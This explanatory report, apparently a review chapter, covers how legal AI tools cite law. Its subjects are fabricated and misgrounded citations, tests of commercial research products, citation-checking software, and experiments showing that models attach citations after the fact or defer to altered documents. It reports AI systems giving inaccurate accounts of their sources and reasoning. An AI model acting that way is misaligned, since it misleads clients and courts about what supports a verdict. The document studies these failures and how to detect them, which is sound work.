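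If neither the model's confidence nor its second opinion is reliable, citations have to be checked outside the model. Alrajeh proposes that software look up every cited article in the official text before the user sees the citation. In practice, the software would split the citation into instrument, article and paragraph, find that provision in an official collection, and select the version in force on the relevant date. It would then print the wording beside the flag, or mark the citation as unconfirmed if it couldn't find the provision. For clause 9.2, the client would see the text of Article 33(2) as well as its number.

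Alrajeh expects this to turn nearly all the fabrications in the study into visible warnings, and compares it to the study's automatic scoring. But the scoring program had the correct article for every question, which a live system lacks. Software that checks only whether an article exists will approve a citation that is off by one article. That check would have caught only one of the 4,940 citations from Claude Fable 5.2. With the best models, nearly all the benefit comes from showing the article's wording to someone who reads it.

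The date matters because a correct section number can lead to the wrong version of the text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that half of 156,650 Thai court decisions cite law that has since changed. In one case from 2014, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister's death. The section then in force did not include siblings, but a later amendment added them. A model using the current text cited the correct section but wrongly found her eligible. The relevant version is normally the current one for a new contract, and usually the one in force at the time for a past breach.

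*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark of errors by legal agents, gives examples from Chinese law that show how much catching errors depends on a reader. The table lists two of them with errors from the other tests and from clause 9.2.

| Error | Example | Does an existence check catch it? | Can a reader see it in the official text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent article | Article 1300 of China's Civil Code, which has 1,260 articles | Yes | There is no text to show |
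| Repealed article | Article 32 of the Saudi PDPL | Only if the collection records repeals | Yes, if the repeal is marked |
| Wrong article | Article 1062 of China's Civil Code, cited for a couple's joint debts although it governs their joint property | No | Usually |
| Wrong paragraph | Article 33(1) of the GDPR in place of 33(2) | No | Only by checking who must notify whom |
| Outdated or premature text | The current Thai section, applied to the 2014 claim | No | Only if the software shows the version for the right date |

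Software could do some of the reading, but not yet dependably. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from US court briefs and gave an agent built on GPT-5 tools to search for the cited cases. It found 84.4% of the errors, including 83% of the misstated holdings but only 53% of the wrong page references. Its F1 of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its alarms pointed to real errors, so a lawyer would still have to check them. The State Bar of California has also proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

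Looking up the cited provisions cannot reveal one that the model failed to cite. When Zubaer and colleagues had models write full legal opinions without access to the statutes, the opinions cited an average of 14.5 provisions, while the reference solution cited 52. All the cited provisions could pass the check even if the rule that decides the case was missing. A look-up also cannot correct a wrong conclusion drawn from the right provision, an error that occurred in 15–22% of the criminal-law responses in the Taiwan test. The fetched text also does not show why the model raised the flag.

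## Legal research tools that link each answer to a source

Legal research vendors have sold their own versions of this look-up since 2023. Their tools use RAG on a database of cases and statutes, and link each citation in the answer to its document. An invented case has no document to link to, so linking removes most of the citations that a model fabricates from memory. It doesn't guarantee that the document supports the sentence that cites it.

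### The Stanford–Yale test of 2024

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) ran the first preregistered test of such claims, registering their questions and method before collecting the answers.

They asked three products 202 questions about US law. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise; one, for example, was a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight by standing in front of someone's solar panels.

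The researchers marked the answers by hand. They checked whether each answer was correct and, if so, whether it was grounded, meaning that its sources supported its key statements. A correct answer was ungrounded if it had no sources and misgrounded if its sources did not support it, for example if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on police questioning, for the right to same-sex marriage. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

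| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, incomplete answers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's own practice articles, had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so the rates do not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary use, but they are enough to refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination.

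LexisNexis could defend its slogan in a narrow sense, since its links did lead to real documents. But Magesh and colleagues point out that this would also be true of a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

### How a real case fails to support a claim

Citations to case law can easily be misgrounded because, as well as the court's ruling, a judgment contains the facts, the parties' arguments, the lower court's ruling and sometimes a statute that the court is about to strike down. Any of these can look like the court's own view when software takes it out of context.

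Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited *Doo v. Packwood* to support the claim that a ban on running a grocery store in a building was potentially unenforceable, but that was the trial court's finding, which the cited decision reversed. In another answer, the tool said a court had recognised users' property rights in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant. Ask Practical Law AI incorrectly stated that the "undue burden" test still governs abortion cases and cited three articles, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

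Better retrieval would not have prevented all of these hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues attributed 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations at least partly to poor retrieval, but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had retrieved the right document.

They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case that carried a warning flag. If so, the reader got no link for the statements most likely to be wrong.

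### What newer tests show

All three products have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a larger comparison published in October 2025, tested three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%. On the quality of the cited sources, the legal products were six points ahead of ChatGPT on average. Overall, all four AI tools scored 74–78%, compared with 69% for the lawyers. These results suggest that a specialised database no longer made answers more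 accurate, though it did somewhat improve the sources. *VLAIR* doesn't report how many citations were misgrounded.

The benchmark does not include the largest vendors. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. The rules allowed any vendor to withdraw, which tends to make the published scores look better. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* still cited the 17–33% figure from 2024 for commercial tools, so a law firm that buys from the market leaders has little recent public evidence to rely on.

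Users still report the same kind of error. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools about a defence of temporary insanity in Missouri and getting an answer that cited a real case but misdescribed it. One lawyer's experience doesn't show how common the error is. *Commit or Abstain?* also describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the court papers conceded that he or she had relied on Westlaw's AI for legal propositions and had not verified them.

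### Does it exist, is it reported faithfully, does it apply?

More detailed recent figures come from China. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, had seven systems, including commercial legal products, write long research reports on 72 legal tasks. They then scored each citation from 0 to 1 on three points:

- **Existence (E).** Can a checker find the cited law or case? A real law that is no longer in force scores 0.5.
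- **Fidelity (F).** Does the report describe the source accurately, with its conditions and exceptions?
- **Applicability (A).** Does the source support the particular claim it is attached to? A source that supports only a narrower claim scores 0.5.

The citation's score is the product *E* × *F* × *A*, so a zero on any point makes the whole score zero. "Fidelity" here means accurate description, not whether the source influenced the answer.

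One of the AI-written reports cited a real appeal judgment but misstated its holding. The report said the court had treated a family's property arrangement as a gift contract. In the case, one party wanted to revoke the transfer of a right to use land, which was made in a clause of the family's property agreement. He argued that the clause was a gift contract, because Chinese law lets a donor revoke some gifts. The court rejected his claim, holding that the clause was one term of a larger family settlement, could not be read on its own, and lacked the gratuitous character of a gift.

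Li and colleagues point to the phrase "gift contract dispute", which probably helped to cause the mistake. The phrase names only the type of dispute. A reader who looked up the case number would find a real judgment about the right family and the right clause, with the words "gift contract" in it. But the citation misrepresents that judgment, and to see this the reader would have to work out who was arguing for the gift and whether he won.

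For clause 9.2, a flag that cites Article 33(1) can fail in two ways. If it states that Article 33(1) gives *processors* 72 hours, it misdescribes the article and fails on fidelity. If it correctly states that *controllers* have 72 hours but marks the supplier's clause as non-compliant on that basis, it relies on an article that doesn't apply. The second error is harder to catch because everything the flag states about the law is true. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for testing directly whether the cited authority supports the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings.

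The seven systems' average scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. A legal product called Farui scored highest, but this overstates Farui's performance because a report without citations automatically scores 1 and every report counts equally, however many citations it contains. Across the 360 statutes that Farui cited, its average score for whether the statute exists was 0.66, the lowest of the seven.

Two further experiments used a single model, Qwen3.6 Plus. When Li and colleagues gave it a search tool for statutes and then another for cases, it cited authority for far more of its analysis, and its case citations rose from 4 to 146. Its citation score fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74. They then had a model revise these reports. The score rose to 0.81 when the reviser was told only which citations did not exist, and to 0.89 when it was given the findings on existence, fidelity and applicability.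 After the existence-only revision, the remaining case citations scored slightly worse on fidelity and applicability than before. The comparison favors the fuller revision, because its reviser was given the kind of findings that would later determine the score. The fuller revision also cut the case citations by about half, to 74.

### Right answers with unsupported sources

A tool can improve its sources without improving its answers. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on 100 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. In one version the model worked from memory, in another it received the results of a single web search, and in a third a "judge" model could trigger further searches until the evidence seemed sufficient. A model from a different company then split each answer into claims and checked each one against its cited source.

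| | Correct answers | Claims supported by the cited source | Claims the cited source did not support | Claims without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 74% | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| One search | 71% | 11% | 51% | 34% |
| Repeated search with a judge | 76% | 24% | 54% | 13% |

The remaining claims had partial support or a source that the checker could not reach. Accuracy hardly changed, and the differences are within the margin of error. Support for claims more than doubled between the second version and the third. The best version still supported only a quarter of its claims, although it got three-quarters of its answers right. The published prompt for the bar questions includes an instruction to use the sources "together with your legal knowledge", so the model could answer from memory and cite a loosely related source.

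The contrast is clearer on a second set of 50 questions, about recent changes in the law. A system that searched once before writing and a model that used its built-in web search both answered 90% correctly, but the first had a citation F1 score of 0.75 and the second 0.22.

The absolute figures are uncertain because human and machine labels matched less often than Yuan and Wang had required in advance. They therefore rely only on the comparisons between systems.

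### When the retrieved law is misleading

Retrieval also creates a new risk, because the search may return an outdated or inapplicable text. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect such texts. The researchers generated 1,127 four-option questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. The models answered first without any documents, then with the two relevant acts, and then with versions of those acts that had altered details, such as dates, scope or the relation between provisions. The prompt allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed incomplete, irrelevant or misleading.

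Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly without documents, 97.5% with the genuine documents and 14.0% with the altered ones. GPT-OSS 120B scored 62.6%, 92.5% and 13.4% under the same conditions. Guessing would give 25%, so the altered documents steered the models towards particular wrong answers, including on many questions they could have answered correctly without documents.

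Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority and that law is more vulnerable than medicine, but their figures only partly support this. The small Llama 3.1 8B resisted false authority best, at 31.8%, but it also gained least from the genuine documents, and the larger of two Qwen models resisted slightly better than the smaller. On medical questions with altered background text, Llama scored only 11.9%, worse than in law.

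It is also debatable how far this is a fault. A research tool is supposed to follow the law it retrieves, even against its own memory, and a model has no sure way to tell that a date in an official-looking text has been changed. The texts were altered deliberately to mislead, so the results don't show how often an ordinary search would mislead a model. They do show how much the answers can depend on the collection being searched. The text of the codes hardly changed the verdicts in the Dutch experiment, but on these questions, which are hard to answer from memory, the retrieved text changed most of the answers. If an agent's copy of the GDPR is out of date, its answer may not reveal this.

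### Software that checks citations

Fabricated citations can reach courts when nobody reads the source. Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, partly from a public tracker of such cases. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that by October 2026 one such tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

To test whether software could catch these errors, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 excerpts. A thousand came from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots to write them, and the researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 were language models' statements of what a case had decided, and 258 of those were wrong. Five models then checked 390 of the excerpts using tools that search case law and the web. Recall is the share of errors found, and precision is the share of alarms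 that were correct. The last column is calculated from the precision.

| | Recall | Precision | False alarms per real error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 47.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 20.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 27.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.7% | 24.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.1% | 15.1% | 5.6 |

These figures come from the May 2026 version of the paper. Another version gives GPT-5 slightly higher recall and lower precision. The two versions differ most on wrong page references. GPT-5 found only 18.2% of these in the May version.

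Suppose a set of briefs contains 100 errors. GPT-5 would find 83 of them but raise 174 alarms in total, so a reviewer would also investigate 91 correct citations. At ten minutes each, those would take about 15 hours. Gemini 2.5 Flash would miss 35 of the errors, and the reviewer would spend 43 hours investigating 258 correct citations.

The ratio of real to false alarms would probably be worse in real documents. About a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts contain an error, far more than in most lawyers' work. If the tested excerpts have a similar mix, GPT-5 raised roughly 30 false alarms for every 100 sound citations. In a brief with 95 sound citations and five bad ones, it would then find about four of the bad ones and raise about 28 false alarms. Only about one alarm in eight would be real, and a busy reviewer may well stop reading them. These figures are rough because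 one citation can set off several alarms.

Some false alarms come from limited access to legal sources. The test included 129 sound citations that did not turn up in a search of CourtListener, a free database. Qwen3.5 flagged 66% of these as errors and GPT-5 flagged 24%, so a checker connected to a full commercial database should raise fewer false alarms. The software also found more than ten mistakes that human authors had made in the original briefs. All five models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

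### What a link to the source achieves

With a link, a client can open Article 33(2) and check the flag on clause 9.2 without knowing how the software produced it. The client can also catch the agent's mistake this way, provided they check whom the article binds.

For a judgment, a link to the first page is much less useful. The errors in the Westlaw and Chinese examples would have been easier to see if the link had led to the exact paragraph and the flag had identified the speaker as the court, a party or the court below. The reader also needs to know whether a later decision has overruled the case.

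A link applies only to the sentence it is attached to, and web links can stop working. Yuan and Wang found that whether a checker could reach a source depended on when and from where it tried. A supplier can avoid that problem by saving the cited passage and its version date with the flag.

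## Citations added after the answer: an experiment with planted text

A link lets a reader check whether Article 33(2) supports the flag on clause 9.2, but not whether the article influenced the flag. To test for influence, a tester has to change the model's input and see whether the citation changes too. Wallat and colleagues published the first direct test of this kind in December 2024 and a fuller version in 2025.

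### Planting a phrase

They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, on 1,444 general-knowledge questions from real users. The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a question and five Wikipedia passages, and answers with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase, typically about four tokens (words or parts of words), to the end of another passage. Here they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
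3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the phrase. In this case it cited passages 1 and 2 and the Nixon passage.

The Nixon passage is unrelated to the film, and the model had already given the same answer without it. The researchers planted phrases in three kinds of document.

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase returned in the new answer | Altered document cited for it | Rate |
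|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 (70%) | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 (68%) | 273 | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 (63%) | 290 | 55% |

The rates cover only the cases in which the original phrase returned, because the researchers otherwise had no matching statement whose citations they could compare. The 273 cases are 39% of all 702 cases in the second row.

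### What the 57% measures

In the experiment, the model cited text planted in one kind of document 57% of the time. The paper's abstract states this as "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness", which sounds as if more than half of the model's citations were unfaithful. The experiment did not examine the model's original citations, such as those to passages 1 and 2, which may have been faithful. The paper's conclusion more precisely applies the figure to "such insertions".

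The test also measures only part of post-rationalisation, namely how the model attaches its sources. The results show that Command R+ often attaches sources by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model could have read the actor's name in passage 1 and then cited every passage that contained it.

A citation to the altered passage may even be reasonable, since a reader might also take a passage about *Rocky* that ends with the words "Carl Weathers" as weak support for the answer. This objection applies less to the 12% for random documents. As a check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage. It produced the original phrase again in 14–21% of cases, although they had expected almost none. When given the documents it had originally cited, the model repeated the phrase in only about 30–40% of cases, so its answers were unstable even with good sources.

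Citing by matching words is a particular risk in law, because legal texts reuse phrases. "Without undue delay" appears in Articles 33(1), 33(2) and 34(1) of the GDPR, so an agent that matches words could cite any of the three even if no one planted text. But an experiment with one model and general-knowledge questions can't show how often this happens in legal flags.

### Later tests on other models

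Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, the model cited it for 14.0% of statements on questions from the collection Wallat and colleagues had used. The rates were 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on one based on web pages. When they planted the words in passages from unrelated questions, the rate on the original collection was 10.8%.

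The result for random documents therefore replicated well, but the 57% fell to 14%. One likely reason is the citation format. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source, whereas Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average and could add another. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every case, including those in which the phrase did not reappear. The models differed too, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed.

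The replication added a control missing from the original by checking how often the model cited the passage with nothing planted in it. The rate was zero by definition for relevant, uncited passages and 17 in 7,625 for unrelated ones, so the planted words caused nearly all of the citations.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web-page questions (5.9% against 2.9%). The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but the agents worked from fixed passages and could not search. Evidence that a vendor's model has become more accurate therefore doesn't show that its citations have become more faithful.

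Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the other part of post-rationalisation, whether the answer came from memory. They took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the model again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false value and relied on memory if it repeated the original. Across six small and medium-sized open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

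These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so the lower figure is the better estimate. More worryingly, the four larger models still attached citations to 89–100% of their claims from memory, although the researchers had removed the claimed value from every passage. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory.

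Evidence from inside a model also points to shallow matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the subject of the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering, though they traced this in one small model on one-fact questions.

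### Removing a source and comparing

A more general way to measure a source's influence is to take it away. The tester keeps the wording of the flag fixed and has the model calculate how probable that wording is, first with all the sources and then without the cited one:

influence = log *p*(flag | all sources) − log *p*(flag | all sources but the cited one)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the flag, and log is the natural logarithm. A score near zero means removing the source made little difference, and a negative score means the source made the flag less likely. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities and is usually tiny, so software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

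For clause 9.2, the tester should score only the verdict, "possible breach", not the citation. Removing Article 33(2) from the input would make the words "Article 33(2)" less likely even if the model produced the verdict from memory. The table uses invented probabilities for three situations.

| Situation | *p* with all sources | *p* without Article 33(2) | Influence of Article 33(2) | *p* without any sources | Influence of all sources |
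|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Article 33(2) supplies the rule | 0.60 | 0.06 | 2.30 | 0.06 | 2.30 |
| The EDPB guidelines repeat the rule | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.30 |
| The model learned the rule in training | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

In the first situation, the article makes the verdict ten times as likely, so its score is log(0.60/0.06) = 2.30. In the second, the article's score is close to zero because the guidelines still supply the same rule when the article is removed. The guidelines would also score close to zero if the tester removed only them. Someone writing a report from these two scores would wrongly conclude that neither source mattered.

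Removing all the sources at once helps distinguish the second situation from the third. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses both measurements, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If removing one source changes little but removing all of them changes a lot, several sources probably contain the same information. If neither removal changes much, the model could have produced the verdict without any of the sources.

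A model that can state a rule from memory may still have taken it from the passage. Abbas and colleagues found 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages. When the passages contained a false value, the model followed them in 191 of the 220 cases. A low score on the removal test is therefore weak evidence that a citation is unfaithful if the model can already recall the rule. This applies to the GDPR, because the models in Alrajeh's test could name nearly all the right GDPR articles from memory. The removal test should be more informative for the Saudi law, which they recalled much less well.

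Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, demonstrated the problem by training models on a set of cybersecurity texts. Under three of the four scoring methods they tested, all based on the probability of the response, scores shifted down after training. They then tried to use the scores to tell whether a passage came from the training texts or was new to the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

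Removal can also reveal influence from sources that the answer doesn't cite. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered whether the film director Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents listed in a human-made answer key. Removing the ten retrieved documents one at a time showed that one cited document had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. Because a change in the citations alone counted as influence, the example doesn't prove that all seven helped to produce the answer.

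### ContextCite and related methods

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that removes many sources at once. It splits the input into sentences, deletes a random selection of them, half on average, and records how probable the original answer remains. After 32 rounds, it fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight for its effect on the answer. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, since an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for an input of 98 sentences, while removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 rounds.

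Random removal partly solves the problem of repeated information. Article 33(2) and the guidelines are both missing in about a quarter of the rounds. If the flag on clause 9.2 becomes unlikely only in those rounds, the linear model gives each source roughly half of their joint effect, whereas removing them one at a time gave almost nothing. If three sources repeated the rule, each would get only about a quarter of the joint effect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the method to struggle when many sources contain the same information.

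They describe another weakness that matters for legal reasoning. Suppose a flag first states that a processor must notify without undue delay and then concludes that ten business days is too long. The second sentence follows from the first, so it may remain just as probable after the tester removes Article 33(2). The article would then appear to have no influence on the conclusion, even though it influenced it through the first sentence. Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. For example, Article 33(3) refers to the notification in paragraph 1, which a reader can't identify without that paragraph.

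ContextCite is more dependable for finding text that strongly changes an answer. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It is much weaker at identifying answers the model gave from memory, scoring 0.507 in the test by Abbas and colleagues, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some other methods, such as MIRAGE, use the model's internals to link parts of an answer to passages. Others try to reduce the computation needed. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token with far fewer runs, provided that the model's behaviour satisfies a stability assumption. Abbas and colleagues built a detector that compares the model's predictions for a specific date or number with and without the passages.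 It averaged 0.79 on the same scale, but at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory. The table shows how much computation the methods need, mostly based on the comparison by Abbas and colleagues. A pass is one run of the model over the text.

| Method | Cost per claim | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each source in turn | One pass per source, plus one with all of them | Token probabilities |
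| ContextCite | 32 to 256 passes | Token probabilities |
| MIRAGE | Two forward passes and one backward pass | The model's internals |
| Detector by Abbas and colleagues | Two passes | Token probabilities |

ContextCite's passes can run in parallel, and one set covers every statement in an answer.

A different approach is to select the passages before writing. Wallat and colleagues mention one such design, *Attribute First, Then Generate*, by Slobodkin and colleagues (2024). In a strict version, the system chooses a passage for each sentence and shows the model only that passage while it writes the sentence. This adds calls to the model but prevents other documents from influencing the sentence, though the model's memory still can.

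Choosing documents before writing the answer does not by itself make citations faithful. Command R+ also chose which documents to cite before it wrote its answer, but it still had access to the others. In 522 answers it cited fewer documents than it had chosen, and planted text still led it to cite documents.

### What a user of a hosted model can run

According to Abbas and colleagues, closed frontier models do not expose the token probabilities that these methods need. A firm using such a model through a provider can still estimate the removal score by counting how often the agent flags a clause with and without the cited source. For clause 9.2, it runs the review twenty times with Article 33(2) among the sources and twenty times without it, using the provider's normal settings so that the answers can vary. If the agent flags the clause 18 times with the article and 5 times without it,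 the estimated influence is log(0.90/0.25) = 1.28. A fall from 18 to 15 could easily be chance. If the agent never flags the clause without the article, the logarithm has no finite value, and the firm should report the counts instead.

The agent must not be able to search for the missing article during the test. The firm should also remove commentary that repeats the rule, first on its own and then together with the article, to avoid the mistake shown in the second row of the table of invented probabilities.

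The planted-text test is even simpler because it needs only the finished answers. A tester could add the words "without undue delay" to the retrieved copy of Article 20, on data portability, and run the review again. If the agent now cites Article 20 for the supplier's duty to report a breach, it is matching words. As in the replication, the tester should run the unaltered version several times to check whether the agent sometimes cites Article 20 without the added words.

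Both tests require control over the text that reaches the model. A client who receives flags from a finished product usually lacks this control and would have to ask the supplier to run the tests. At forty runs each, four hundred contracts would take 16,000 runs, so a supplier would probably test a sample. A sample of twenty flags would take 800 runs and should include both familiar and obscure laws.

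## Does the verdict change when the cited law changes?

Planting or removing text in a source shows whether that source affects the output. For legal work, a more direct test is to keep the facts fixed and change the law. If an agent flags clause 9.2 because of what Article 33(2) requires, it should stop flagging the clause when asked about an article the clause cannot breach. If it still flags the clause, the citation does not explain the verdict, even if the citation is correct.

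Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) ran this test in *Cited but Not Consulted* on seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one, Legal-Δ-14B, had extra training in legal reasoning.

### Same facts, different authority

Each model read a set of facts and a question about one authority. It had to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict in a fixed format. The researchers then repeated the question with a different authority. They used four collections of legal texts, which the table lists by short name. The ranges cover all the models and pairs of authorities tested on the full samples.

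| Dataset | What the model reads | What changes | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | The facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights | The treaty article, for example from Article 8 (private and family life) to Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment) | 31.0–65.5% |
| SCOTUS | The first 6,000 characters of a US Supreme Court opinion | The area of law, for example from criminal procedure to economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
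| ContractNLI | A non-disclosure agreement | The obligation that the agreement may contain, from notice of compelled disclosure to no solicitation | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | An excerpt from a US judgment, with five candidate holdings | The name of the precedent, which becomes "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority does not reliably show whether the verdict depends on it.

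The naming rate alone supports part of this conclusion. The question already contained the legal authority and the prompt instructed the models to name one, so most of them repeated it in their opening sentence. A client can learn almost nothing about the cause of a flag from a citation that appears whether or not the law matters to the answer. The other part of the conclusion, that verdicts often did not depend on the law, is harder to establish.

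### Reading the verdict before the model writes it

The researchers also wanted to know when each model settled on its verdict. At every token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, from which its last layer predicts the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies that last step to the hidden state at other points in the text:

*P*ₜ = softmax(*W* · LN(*h*ₜ))

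Here *h*ₜ is the hidden state at the end of sentence *t*, LN rescales it, the matrix *W* turns the rescaled state into a score for every possible token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers took the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" for SCOTUS and ContractNLI, and of the digits 0 to 4 for CaseHOLD. Because the ECHR verdicts are phrases of several tokens, for that dataset they took the 200 most likely next tokens and counted those that suggested a violation or no violation, after correcting for how often each kind of word turned up in general.

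A sentence receives a label only if the leading verdict scores at least 1.5 times as high as the runner-up. The commitment step is the earliest sentence from which the label stays the same as the final one. The figures below are invented for a five-sentence analysis of clause 9.2.

| Sentence | YES | NO | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates Article 33(2) | 0.24 | 0.20 | None |
| 2. Notes the ten business days | 0.45 | 0.15 | YES |
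| 3. Considers whether complex breaches need longer | 0.30 | 0.36 | None |
| 4. Observes that first notice needs little work | 0.60 | 0.12 | YES |
| 5. Concludes that the clause is a possible breach | 0.90 | 0.03 | YES |

The model leans towards YES in sentence 2, but it commits in sentence 4, because sentence 3 has no label.

Sadhu and colleagues found no case in which a model committed to a verdict before first naming the authority, which would have suggested post-rationalisation. But their method had little chance of finding one, because the models usually named the authority in their first sentence and the earliest reading comes at the end of a sentence.

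They also checked whether the model named the authority again once it had committed, but this was a poor sign of dependence. On the SCOTUS questions, Qwen3-14B named the area of law again in every case but changed its verdict in only 30% of them. Llama-3.3-70B named it again in 10% of cases and changed its verdict in 76.7%. An explanation that repeatedly cites Article 33(2) therefore gives a client little evidence that the verdict depends on that article.

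### Only some cases are a fair test

A model can be right to keep the same verdict when the cited law changes. Suppose an applicant complains only that a court took nine years to decide a claim. The delay may breach the right to a fair trial in Article 6, but neither Article 8 nor Article 3 is the obvious ground. A model that answers "no violation" under Article 8 and again under Article 3 may have applied each correctly. Because the full samples include such cases, even a perfect model would change its verdict less often on them.

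A fair test uses cases where the correct answer differs between the two cited authorities. Sadhu and colleagues give the example of prison staff reading a prisoner's private medical correspondence without consent, which engages Article 8 but not obviously Article 3. They drew new ECHR and SCOTUS samples in which exactly one of the two authorities applied, and selected the ContractNLI documents whose two answers differed. A model that is always right would change its verdict in every such case.

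Real models make mistakes, so 100% is too high a standard. Suppose a model considers the law each time and is right with probability *p*, and that its errors on the two questions are independent. Its verdict changes if it gets both questions right, and also if it gets both wrong:

P(verdict changes) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

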